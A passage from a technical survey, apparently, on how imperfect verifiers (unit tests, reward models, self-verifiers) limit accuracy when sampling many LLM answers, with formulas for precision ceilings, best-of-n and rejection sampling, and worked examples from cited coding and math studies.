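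These errors were concentrated in a minority of tasks. About two thirds of the tasks that Zhang could score had no false acceptances, and repairing the 18 worst test suites out of 250 would remove about half of the false acceptances seen in training. Measuring error rates per task can therefore help identify which test suites to repair, as well as predict precision.

With formal proofs, the errors to measure are those made in translating the original problem into a formal statement. For example, if the translated statement contains contradictory assumptions, anything can be proved from them, so a valid proof shows nothing about the original problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal benchmarks by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, which reports 4,833 findings, 398 of them proven mechanically. Some of the defects make problems too easy, and others make them impossible to prove.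 Gupta and Joshi also cite a system that translates a model's answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%.

For this kind of verifier, the grader should label statements instead of proofs. If a statement doesn't match the intended problem, every proof of it is a false acceptance, so checking a hundred of them gives no more information than checking one.

### Two quantities called the "false positive rate"

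Some papers use "false positive rate" to mean F, and others use it to mean the share of accepted answers that are wrong. These two quantities can move in opposite directions as the model gets stronger.

Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time, and the verifier has T = 0.9 and F = 0.05 on its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 90 correct and 45 wrong ones, so a third of the accepted answers are wrong. A stronger model is right 80% of the time, but its mistakes are subtler, so F rises to 0.3, while T is 0.95. Out of 1,000 of its answers, the verifier accepts 760 correct and 60 wrong ones, so only 7% of the accepted answers are wrong. This share is lower even though F is six times as high, because far more of the stronger model's answers are correct.

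Xu and colleagues report both quantities. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B and the base rate those results imply. The constraint checks test whether the answer to a logic puzzle has the right format and uses permitted values. The self-verifier is the model looking for errors in its own answers.

| Benchmark and verifier | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Accepted answers that are wrong | Implied base rate |
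|---|---|---|---|
| TACO, public tests | 12.1% | 64.5% | 6% |
| LiveCodeBench, public tests | 10.8% | 24.0% | 25% |
| CodeContests, public tests | 8.7% | 20.7% | 25% |
| ZebraLogic, constraint checks | 65.2% | 73.0% | 19% |
| OlympiadBench, self-verifier | 87.5% | 46.3% | 50% |

On TACO, the public tests catch 88% of wrong programs, but most of the programs they accept are still wrong because the model rarely writes a correct one. On OlympiadBench, the self-verifier accepts almost every answer, yet the answers it accepts are correct more often than the programs accepted on TACO. Filtering with the self-verifier raises the share of correct answers by only about three percentage points.

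Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong and found that it is higher for weaker models. Iyengar measured F on programs that Stroebl and colleagues released and found that it rises with the model's accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. Iyengar presents this as a replication of their finding, but the two results concern different quantities, and both can be true.

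Zhang's 15.3% is also a share of accepted programs. Gupta and Joshi reverse this by describing it as the share of programs accepted by the original tests among those that fail the extended tests. Using it as F in the precision formula would give the wrong answer. The same mistake is possible with false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite the finding from *TinyV* that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, but this is not the share of correct answers that the checker rejected.

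Error rates can also be measured per task. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. This figure measures how many tasks have test gaps that a deliberate search can find, but it is a poor guide to how often a model's wrong patch will pass by accident. The denominator shows which quantity a paper reports, and it can be all wrong answers, all accepted answers, or all tasks.

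### How error rates change with stronger models

Zhou and colleagues found that F can rise a lot when the answers come from a stronger model. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics answers, it caught 68% of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B but 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so F rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Since T can't exceed 1, T/F was at most 3.1 for the weaker model and 1.2 for the stronger one, so filtering the stronger model's answers could gain almost nothing.

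This comparison used only questions on which every model had given at least one wrong answer, so the result can't simply reflect the strong model failing on harder questions. Zhou and colleagues attribute the change to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a verifier can notice without solving the problem. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there to a wrong answer. In a separate check, solutions from stronger models had fewer surface-level errors, which supports this explanation.

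Frontier models show a similar pattern. Zhang had two of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, score programs that had passed the original MBPP tests. DeepSeek's scores ranked a correct program above a wrong one 89% of the time when the wrong programs came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only 62% of the time when both programs came from DeepSeek itself. For MiMo, the figures were 79% and 64%. Each model judged the other's programs about as accurately as its own. This suggests that accuracy fell because the programs were harder to judge, not because the models favoured their own work, though the comparison covers only two models and one benchmark.

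When a verifier gives scores, some of the change in its error rates between models is easy to correct by resetting the threshold. Iyengar compared answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B under 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only nine still accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers, about as many as chance would produce. The reward models had given higher scores to the larger model's answers, right and wrong alike. Pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to adjust, so the only remedy is to add better tests.

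These verifiers all worked without a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi regard it as an open hypothesis that verifiers with a reference drift in the same way. Huang and colleagues found that T tends to fall for answer-matching rules as models improve, because stronger models solve questions whose answers are complicated expressions that the rules fail to match to the reference.

### When to measure again

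The verifier's error rates need to be measured again whenever the answering model changes, including after each round of training on its own accepted answers. New question types, a new prompt or answer format, and a new version or setting of the verifier are also reasons to repeat the measurement. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which changing only how the final answer was extracted could shift measured accuracy on mathematics by up to 10 points.

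Their survey ends with a reporting protocol that also works as a checklist for one's own records. Under the protocol, researchers should report the verifier's exact version and extraction settings, and its false positive and false negative rates on the trained model's own answers at both the start and the end of training. If they report the Youden index instead of these rates, they should include an interval. They should also test whether errors are random or systematic, probe model-based verifiers with answers designed to fool them, and name the grader used for evaluation separately from the verifier. Few published studies give this much detail, which is one reason their error rates are hard to compare.

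Between full measurements, a small continuous check can show when the error rates have changed. Cai and colleagues send some of the answers that a rule rejects (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi) to a small language model and use its verdicts to update the estimated false negative rate during training. For false positives, the trusted grader can label a random sample of newly accepted answers in each round. If all 100 answers in a sample are correct, at most about 3% of the accepted answers are wrong. A rise in the share of wrong answers could come from a lower base rate as well as a higher F, so both then need to be measured again.

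## Choosing the number of samples when the verifier accepts or rejects

If we know p, T and F for a task, we can calculate the chance that accept/reject selection submits a correct answer under any limit on the number of draws. On a single task, raising the limit never lowers this chance, but it cannot raise it above the precision ceiling. Across a mix of easy and hard tasks, a higher limit can still do harm if a wrong submission is worse than none, because the answers accepted late come mostly from tasks the model rarely solves.

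### The success formula for one task

Suppose we draw answers one at a time, submit the first one the verifier accepts, and give up after n rejections. Let a = pT be the probability that a draw is correct and the verifier accepts it. Let s = pT + (1 − p)F be the probability that the verifier accepts a draw at all, right or wrong. We submit a correct answer on draw k if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 draws and then accepts a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹a. Adding these probabilities for the first n draws gives

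success after n draws = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The factor a/s is the precision, and 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of n draws. Iyengar proves that the same formula holds if we draw all n answers first and submit a random one from those accepted. Choosing at random is equivalent to shuffling the answers and taking the first accepted one.

Raising the limit from n to n + 1 adds a(1 − s)ⁿ to the probability of success. This term is never negative, so success never falls as n grows, and it approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. Replacing a with (1 − p)F gives the probability of a wrong submission. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) also gives the average number of draws, (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)/s. The table applies these formulas to the earlier example, with p = 0.2, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1.

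| Limit on draws | Coverage | Correct submission | Wrong submission | No submission | Average draws used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 8% | 74% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 36% | 31% | 14% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 24% | 22% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 29% | 5% | 3.7 |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 31% | 0.2% | 3.8 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 69% | 31% | 0% | 3.8 |

Coverage approaches 100% because the model eventually writes a correct answer, but success levels off at 69% because the verifier sometimes accepts a wrong answer first.

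With a limit of one draw, the filter lowers success from 20% to 18%, since it rejects some correct answers and leaves no second attempt. Iyengar found a larger loss for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, the agent resolved 32.5% of the issues without a filter and 25.1% when an attempt was submitted only if a language-model verifier scored it at least 0.5. With a single attempt, a filter is useful only for avoiding wrong submissions.

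The verifier has a 95% chance of accepting something within ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s) draws, or about 3/s when s is small. This takes 10 draws in the table's example. With the same verifier and a base rate of 0.02, it takes 25 draws, and the ceiling is 15.5%. If the model can never solve the task, s equals F, and the verifier will probably accept a wrong answer within 29 draws.

The formula also holds when the verifier's mistakes are systematic. For example, the tests for problem 58 always pass the function that loses the sorted order, so F on that problem includes the share of wrong versions with this fault. The formula is exact if the draws are independent and p, T and F are the values for this model on this task. It can fail if the model sees its earlier rejected answers, because each draw then depends on the ones before it.

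For a set of tasks, we apply the formula to each task and average the results, so the ceiling for the set is the average of the per-task ceilings. This average can be far below the precision pooled over all accepted answers.

### Why a few draws don't reveal the ceiling

When n is small, an imperfect verifier performs almost as well as one that never accepts a wrong answer. The table shows this for a hard task with p = 0.02, T = 0.9 and F = 0.01.

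| Limit on draws | Coverage | Success if F were 0 | Success with F = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 30.5% | 27.9% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 83.7% | 60.9% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 64.7% |

If two verifiers judge the same draws and agree on every correct answer, but one never accepts a wrong answer, their submissions can differ only when the other accepts at least one wrong answer. The chance of that in n draws is at most n(1 − p)F, and Iyengar proves that the loss in success can't exceed this amount. For five draws in the table, the bound is 4.9 percentage points and the actual loss is 0.2. The loss is much smaller because a false acceptance lowers success only when the verifier would otherwise have accepted a correct answer.

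This makes it risky to extrapolate from a short run. Iyengar fitted a power law, which kept rising, to success rates from 32 samples per task with a simulated verifier whose F averaged 0.1. Its predictions for up to 8,192 samples were wrong by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.9 points for the success formula with rates estimated from the same samples. The two errors differed by only 0.6 points when the verifier was the public tests for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, where F is zero on most tasks. We should estimate the ceiling from p, T and F because the early part of the success curve may not show it.

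### Measuring the ceiling with unit tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on short Python tasks, in a study first released in 2024 as *Inference Scaling FLaws* and published in its final version at ICLR 2026. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine whether a program that passed was correct. After removing faulty tasks, they had 150 from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP. They used at least 50 programs per task from each model, and 200 from most models on HumanEval, with models ranging from CodeGen-6B to GPT-4o.

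With unlimited draws, a model's accuracy on a task is the share of its passing programs that are correct. Averaged over tasks, this share rose roughly in a straight line with the model's single-sample accuracy. Weaker models therefore had lower ceilings, and a weaker model with unlimited samples can't match one sample from a stronger model if

the stronger model's single-sample accuracy > the weaker model's accuracy among answers that pass.

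Many of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o for this reason. For example, the model with p = 0.2, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 has a ceiling of 69%, so no number of draws will make it as accurate as a model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt. It could match that model only if F were below 0.075. This comparison also favors the weaker model, because only the weaker model has a verifier.

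Poor tests on some tasks caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct. The relation between a model's accuracy and its ceiling was stronger on these tasks. Better tests for them would raise the ceiling most for weaker models.

The measured ceilings are uncertain for two reasons. Some models never produced a passing program for some tasks, so their ceilings on those tasks are unknown. For Command Light, this was true of a substantial fraction of HumanEval tasks even after 1,000 samples each. The extended tests are also sometimes wrong. Stroebl and colleagues note that any bugs these tests miss would make the true ceilings lower still. But Zhang audited MBPP programs from other models and found that fewer than half of those that failed only the extended tests were actually wrong, which suggests that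 the MBPP ceilings are too low. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every passing program failed the extended tests, but this wouldn't catch a test that wrongly fails only some correct programs.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. Iyengar's replication in October 2026 reused the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released, so it adds no newer models on these two benchmarks. The rank correlation between F and single-sample accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP. F also rose with single-sample accuracy across three models tested on CodeContests.

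A weaker model has a lower ceiling because it writes many more wrong programs for each correct one, even though each wrong program is less likely to pass the tests than a stronger model's. Stroebl and colleagues suggested a different explanation, that weaker models tend to write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. The inequality holds under either explanation, and it applies to newer models once someone has measured their rates.

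### When a wrong submission is worse than none

The analysis so far has treated a wrong submission the same as no submission. But a program with a hidden bug can do more damage than reporting that the search failed. Wrong programs that pass the original tests may also be harder to read. Stroebl and colleagues found that they broke the requested rules for naming style, line length and comments more often than correct programs did.

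Suppose half of our tasks are easy, with p = 0.8, and half are hard, with p = 0.01. The verifier has T = 1 and F = 0.05 on both. A correct submission scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and no submission scores 0. We can't tell in advance which tasks are hard, so we use the same limit on all of them.

| Draw | Hard tasks among those still open | Wrong answers among those accepted on this draw | Mean reward if this is the limit |
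|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% | 0.375 |
| 2 | 83% | 23% | 0.432 |
| 3 | 96% | 54% | 0.429 |
| 10 | 100% | 83% | 0.335 |
| Unlimited | | | 0.156 |

The mix of tasks changes between draws, even though T and F stay the same. The verifier accepts an answer to 81% of the easy tasks on the first draw and another 15% on the second. By the third draw, 96% of the tasks without an accepted answer are hard, and on a hard task a false acceptance is about five times as likely as a correct one. More than half of the answers accepted on that draw are wrong, so the mean reward falls.

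Correct submissions still increase with every draw, from 40.5% at a limit of one to 58% with no limit. Someone who counted only these would conclude that more draws always help. Pooled precision, which is 93% for one draw per task, would be even more misleading. (The same shift towards hard tasks puts more wrong answers into training data when we collect it by sampling hard questions many times.)

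Stroebl and colleagues tested this with real programs on HumanEval. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct submission and 0 for no submission, and tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 for a wrong one. For each limit up to 200 draws, they averaged the reward over 1,000 random orderings of the same 200 programs per task. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. As in the example, this happened because most tasks were either easy or very hard for a given model, and false acceptances were more likely on the hard ones.

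The researchers also built a version of the success formula that splits tasks into two groups. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks were easy, with an average base rate of 0.87, and the rest were hard, with an average of 0.13. With T = 1 and F = 0.25, the formula gives the following results, in units of the reward for a correct submission and with no charge for computation.

| Penalty for a wrong submission | Best limit on draws | Mean reward at that limit | Mean reward with no limit |
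|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.525 | 0.518 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.472 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.339 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.118 | −0.419 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −1.554 |

If the penalty is below about 0.6, even the hard tasks are worth continuing, so there is no finite best limit. At 0.7 the best limit is three draws, but removing the limit barely lowers the reward. At a penalty of 4, one draw per task earns a small positive reward, while unlimited draws give a large negative one. Above about 5, it is best not to attempt the tasks. In the same two-group analysis, Stroebl and colleagues found that a penalty of 10 made zero the best limit for almost all their models.

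The study's conclusion that the best number of attempts is often below 10 is not a general rule, because it depends on the base rates of these models, the quality of the HumanEval tests and the penalty. The study gives no evidence about which penalty applies in practice. The best number of attempts also varied widely between models. Later acceptances became less reliable quickly for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, for which the best number was much higher, especially at low penalties. The researchers could not explain the difference.

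### When to stop and when to abstain

We can calculate the best limit by asking what one more draw is worth. Let v be the value of a correct submission, ℓ the loss from a wrong one, and c the cost of drawing and checking an answer. No submission is worth zero. An extra draw after the first n happens only if the verifier rejected all of them, which has probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Emadi shows that raising the limit from n to n + 1 therefore changes the expected value by

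(1 − s)ⁿ [v·pT − ℓ(1 − p)F − c].

The bracket doesn't contain n, so it has the same sign at every draw. On a single task with known rates, we should either keep drawing until the verifier accepts a sample or not draw at all. In Emadi's example, p = 0.2, T = 0.9, F = 0.05, v = 1, ℓ = 5 and drawing is free. The bracket is 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02, so each extra draw lowers the expected value even though it makes a correct submission more likely.

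When drawing is free, the bracket is positive exactly when

precision > ℓ / (v + ℓ).

If a wrong submission loses as much as a correct one gains, precision must exceed 50% for submitting to be worthwhile. If it loses four times as much, precision must exceed 80%, and at eight times, 89%. In Emadi's example, the precision is 81.8%, below the required 83.3%. This is a case of Chow's rule, which is to commit to an answer only if its probability of being correct is above a threshold set by the losses from an error and from abstaining. *Odds Law* (2026) states the rule for verifier scores.

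A finite limit above zero on the number of draws becomes useful when we don't know how hard each task is, because each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. Suppose a fraction wᵢ of tasks belongs to group i, where the verifier accepts a draw with probability sᵢ. After n rejections, that group's weight is wᵢ(1 − sᵢ)ⁿ. Another draw is worthwhile if the average of the groups' brackets, using these weights, is positive.

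With a labelled pilot, we can apply this rule without dividing tasks into groups. For each draw number, we find what share of the answers first accepted on that draw are correct and compare it with ℓ/(v + ℓ). In the example with easy and hard tasks, the share must exceed 50%. It is 77% on the second draw and 46% on the third, so the best limit is two draws. If drawing costs c, another draw is worthwhile only if the average gain per open task also exceeds c.

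Much higher sample limits are worth checking too, because the reward can fall and then rise again as the limit increases. This can happen when some hard tasks have tests with no false positives. The reward falls at first as the verifier accepts wrong answers to other tasks, then rises as further sampling finds rare correct answers to those hard tasks.

Knowing in advance which tasks are hard would be better than inferring it from rejections. In the example, we could draw samples without limit on the easy tasks and skip the hard ones, which would raise the mean reward from 0.432 to 0.488. A model's confidence might help identify the hard tasks, since Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that it predicts which questions the model tends to get right.

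If the stakes are high enough, we should abstain without drawing any samples. With the verifier in the first table, the odds that an accepted answer is correct are 9:4. Once the loss from a wrong submission exceeds 2.25 times the gain from a correct one, we shouldn't submit even an accepted answer, so running the verifier achieves nothing. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for agents deciding whether to act on stored information. As the stakes rise, checking becomes more valuable at first, but eventually becomes worthless because even a passed check can't justify acting. With a perfect verifier, checking can remain worthwhile at any stakes, provided we lose less by checking than by abstaining unnecessarily. When we abstain, we can still pass the task to a stronger model or a person.

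Highest-score selection always submits a sample unless we add a threshold. Dorner and colleagues prove that it is less accurate than rejection sampling for the same compute.

Stopping at the first acceptance also saves draws. In Iyengar's simulations based on CodeContests, it succeeded about as often as using the full budget on every task, at 5–25% lower cost. When many tasks share one budget, it can help to leave a task before solving it. *Reset-and-Discard (ReD) Improves Coverage at every Budget under Inference Power-Law Scaling* shows that working on each task until it is solved gives diminishing returns as total attempts grow. Its alternative policy for moving between tasks maximises the expected number of tasks solved at every budget, even with an imperfect verifier.

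### How restrictive the ceiling is

A ceiling below 100% can still be far above the base rate. On the hard task with p = 0.02, T = 0.9 and F = 0.01, unlimited draws raise accuracy from 2% to 65%. If F is 0.002, they raise it to 90%. A model that is right once in 50 attempts can become quite reliable if the tests are strict enough and there is enough compute to draw many samples.

Success can also keep rising well beyond 10 samples. In Iyengar's experiment with CodeContests and its public tests, success rose from 2.9% to 15.3% as the budget per task grew from the equivalent of 4 samples from an 8-billion-parameter model to the equivalent of 256. Iyengar chose the models and sample counts to suit each budget, and counted a wrong submission the same as no submission. The public tests seldom accepted wrong programs, so extra samples could raise success much more than with the HumanEval tests.

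When the verifier has no false positives (F = 0), the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pT)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows on any task where p and T are above zero. No wrong answer is accepted, so the penalty for submitting one doesn't matter, and drawing is worthwhile whenever v·pT exceeds c. A proof checker has no false positives if the formal statement matches the intended problem. If it rejects a valid proof or runs out of time on one, we only need more draws. Stroebl and colleagues note an exception, where the checker rejects every correct solution the model can produce, but they don't know whether this happens in practice.

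For other verifiers, a measured F of zero supports only a limited number of draws. If a verifier rejects all 300 wrong answers in a test, F could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, 10 draws on a task the model can't solve would produce a wrong submission about 10% of the time, and 100 draws would produce one 63% of the time. Before allowing ten times as many draws, we should therefore test the verifier on about ten times as many wrong answers.

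## Choosing n when the highest-scoring answer is submitted

The accuracy of best-of-n depends on how often the highest-scoring answers are correct. Drawing more answers tends to raise the winning score but doesn't always raise accuracy. If a few wrong answers outscore all the correct ones, accuracy rises with n at first, then peaks and falls towards zero. Results can look excellent up to the peak, so choosing n safely requires labelled answers from the top of the score range.

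### How the winning answer changes with n

If a verifier's scores never tie, then on average a share 1/(n + 1) of the model's answers to a question would score higher than the highest-scoring of n samples. That share is 50% for n = 1, 9% for n = 10 and 1% for n = 100. At n = 100, the submitted answer comes from the top-scoring 5% of the model's answers more than 99% of the time, so how the verifier ranks the other 95% among themselves hardly matters.

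Iyengar shows that best-of-n accuracy is the average *local precision* at the winning score, meaning the share of correct answers among those with that score. As n grows, accuracy approaches the local precision at the highest scores. With accept/reject selection, it approaches the share of correct answers among all those scoring above the threshold, which can be higher or lower than at the highest scores.

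Iyengar found both cases in public data. Weaver, a method that combines many weak verifiers into one score, picked a correct answer to 86–93% of MATH-500 questions for n between 4 and 64, while language-model judges did so for about 81%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver reached about 43%, less than the 46–49% from judging each answer once.

### Calculating accuracy from the ROC curve

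Setting a threshold turns a scoring verifier into an accept/reject verifier with its own T and F. The *ROC curve* plots T against F for every threshold, from (0, 0), where no answers pass, to (1, 1), where all answers pass. Dorner and colleagues prove that on a single question, the base rate and the ROC curve determine best-of-n accuracy for every n.

With two draws, both answers are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). In the second case we submit the correct answer if it has the higher score. The probability of that equals the area under the ROC curve, A, so

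accuracy of best-of-2 = p² + 2p(1 − p)A.

With p = 0.3 and A = 0.8, the higher-scoring of two answers is correct with probability 0.09 + 0.336 = 0.426, up from 0.30 for a single draw. The gain is p(1 − p)(2A − 1), which is zero when the verifier ranks at random (A = 0.5) and at most p(1 − p), or 0.21 here.

For larger n, it is easier to calculate the probability of submitting a wrong answer. Pick one of the n answers. It is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it is wrong, let F be the share of wrong answers that outscore it, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The answer wins if the other n − 1 all score lower. Another wrong answer scores lower with probability 1 − F, and a correct one with probability 1 − T(F), where T(F) is the height of the curve at F. Any other answer therefore scores lower with probability

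ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

Averaging over F and adding up the n answers gives Dorner and colleagues' formula,

accuracy of best-of-n = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF.

With a perfect verifier, T(F) = 1 everywhere, and the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies it to three pass-or-fail verifiers at p = 0.3. Each gives only two scores, so best-of-n submits a random accepted answer, or a random rejected one if the verifier accepts none. All three have J = 0.6 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.8.

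| T | F | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 30% | 43% | 68% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 30% | 43% | 63% | 73% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 43% | 51% | 52% | 52% | 52% |

The verifiers perform equally well at n = 2 because only the area under the curve matters at that sample size. By n = 20, the best and worst are 46 points apart. The best misses 40% of correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, while the worst accepts every correct answer along with many wrong ones. People often compare reward models by this area, but it is a poor guide to how they will perform with many samples.

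When n is large, ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ is close to zero except where F is tiny, so only the start of the curve affects accuracy. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the curve starts at T = 0 with a finite slope k, accuracy approaches kp / (kp + 1 − p). This is the earlier odds formula with k in place of T/F. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, the curve starts above zero and accuracy approaches 100%.

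They also prove that when answers are simply right or wrong, accuracy never falls as n grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. The slope at each point compares how common that score is among correct and wrong answers, so on a concave curve, answers with higher scores are at least as likely to be correct. A larger n raises the winner's score and therefore can't make the winner less likely to be correct.

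### A verifier that fails as n grows

Suppose p = 0.3 and the verifier ranks answers perfectly, except that 1% of wrong answers outscore everything else. These make up 0.7% of all answers. The submission is correct if the n draws include none of them and at least one correct answer. The probability of drawing none of them is 0.993ⁿ, and the probability of drawing only ordinary wrong answers is 0.693ⁿ, so

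accuracy = 0.993ⁿ − 0.693ⁿ.

| n | Perfect verifier | 1% of wrong answers score highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 51% |
| 5 | 83% | 81% |
| 11 | 98% | 91% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 87% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% |
| 500 | 100% | 3% |

Accuracy peaks at n = 11 because by then we almost certainly have a correct answer, and further draws mostly raise the chance that a wrong answer scores higher. This ROC curve stays at zero until F = 0.01 and then jumps to 1, so it is far from concave, even though its area of 0.99 would normally be considered excellent.

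The best n also depends on the base rate p. With the same 1% blind spot, the best n is 4 when p = 0.8 and 55 when p = 0.02, where accuracy peaks at only 39%. A single n for a mixed set of questions will be too large for the easy ones and too small for the hard ones.

How the errors are spread across questions also matters. Suppose 100 questions all have p = 0.3, and the verifier ranks every wrong answer above every correct one on one question but makes no mistakes on the other 99. The share of wrong answers that outscore the correct ones is still 1% overall, but average accuracy rises to 99% as n grows and stays there. A pooled error rate can't be used to distinguish this harmless case from the one in the table.

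Accept/reject selection can avoid the fall with the same verifier. If we set the threshold so that every correct answer just passes, T = 1 and F = 0.01. Precision is then 97.7%, and we need 3.3 draws on average. The faulty answers still pass, but they no longer outrank the correct ones. A threshold above the correct answers' scores would accept only wrong answers, so this approach also depends on knowing which answers score highest.

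### Why small n cannot predict large n

In the table above, the two verifiers are almost indistinguishable up to n = 5. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that a verifier's accuracy up to any number of draws N does not determine its accuracy at larger n. For any verifier whose best-of-n accuracy approaches a limit below 100%, there is another with practically the same accuracy at every n up to N that eventually reaches 100%, and a third that also matches it up to N but eventually falls to zero.

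A small change to the ranking can barely affect accuracy at small n but determine it at large n. With p = 0.3, moving one in every 10,000 wrong answers to the top changes accuracy at n = 100 by at most 0.7 points. At n = 100,000, the probability that the sample contains none of these answers is only 0.1%, so accuracy is close to zero. Moving one in every 10,000 correct answers to the top instead would bring accuracy toward 100% as n grows. If the accuracy curve is known to be concave, accuracy cannot fall as n grows, but it could still level off or keep rising to 100%.

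Dorner and colleagues tested the theory using Qwen3 and Llama models to write and score the answers. The verifying model reasoned about each answer and gave it a mark from 0 to 10, and most tests used the average of five marks. For each of a few questions, the researchers scored 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curves and compared the predicted accuracy with simulated selection. The predictions were very accurate, but the predictions and simulations used the same 1,000 answers, so this tests the formulas more than forecasting. On one GSM8K question, the verifiers performed almost identically up to n = 3 and then diverged.

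The proofs cover single questions, so the paper also tests the methods on all of GSM8K and MATH500, with Qwen3-1.7B writing the answers. On GSM8K, verification by Qwen3-4B and by the much larger Qwen3-32B gave the same accuracy with few samples, but Qwen3-32B was clearly better with more. Comparing the two verifiers only at small n would have missed this difference.

### Rejection sampling with the same number of draws

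Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a single question with a concave ROC curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n when we set its threshold so that it uses n draws on average. Best-of-n always uses n draws, even if the first answer has the highest possible score. Rejection sampling stops at such an answer, so it can draw more than n answers when the first ones score low and still average n.

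With the verifier from the earlier table that has T = 0.7 and F = 0.1, rejection sampling is right 75% of the time and takes 3.6 draws on average, because the verifier accepts 28% of answers. Best-of-4 is right 58% of the time, and best-of-n takes about 20 draws to reach 75%. As the threshold tightens, the two methods approach the same accuracy if draws are unlimited.

On the full GSM8K and MATH500 sets, rejection sampling was also more accurate at equal average compute, and the gap closed as compute grew. It stopped after at most 25 draws, and a question counted as wrong if no answer passed. Its main drawbacks are that the number of draws varies between questions and that the draws are hard to run in parallel.

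The advantage of accepting an answer that scores above a threshold comes from stopping early, so it disappears once we have drawn all n answers. Iyengar compared selection rules on batches of up to 16 attempts by a coding agent at each SWE-bench Verified issue. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring one solved more issues than submitting a random one that scored above a threshold, for every threshold tested.

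In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) limit how far the submitted answers may depart from the model's usual distribution, a condition Dorner and colleagues don't consider. They found that methods based on rejection sampling suit a tight limit, while best-of-n methods are preferable under a loose one.

### When we know only the average error

All these calculations need the ROC curve, but often we know only a reward model's average error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what any selection method can guarantee in that case. They measure error by ε², the average squared difference between an answer's score and its true quality, over the model's ordinary answers. They judge a method by its *regret*, which is how far the expected quality of its submissions falls below that of some better way of answering.

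The lowest regret that any selection method can guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient C, which measures how much more often a better policy gives its answers than the model does. Coverage here does not mean the probability that at least one sample is correct. If the better policy gives only the model's correct answers, in their usual proportions, C is 1/p, where p is the base rate of correct answers. For any selection method, there are cases in which regret is at least a quarter of √(Cε²), where ε² is the reward model's squared error. Halving this minimum at a given base rate requires a reward model with a quarter of the squared error, and with the same squared error, the minimum is twice as high for a question with a quarter of the base rate.

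Best-of-n can make any particular answer up to n times as likely as it was before. The average squared error on submitted answers can therefore be up to n times as large as on ordinary ones. For right-or-wrong answers, Huang and colleagues' bound on the regret is, up to a constant factor,

e^(−np) + √(nε²).

The first term reflects the chance of drawing no correct answer and falls quickly with n. The second reflects the influence of scoring errors and rises with n without limit. The two balance when n is around (1/p)·ln(1/ε), again up to a constant. If the verifier in the reversal example gives scores close to 1 and 0, ε² is about 0.007 and the formula gives roughly 8 draws. The best n is actually 11, but accuracy at 8 draws is 89%, so the rule works well here even though it uses only the average error. It is still a rough guide, because the constant is unknown and the bound describes the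 worst case.

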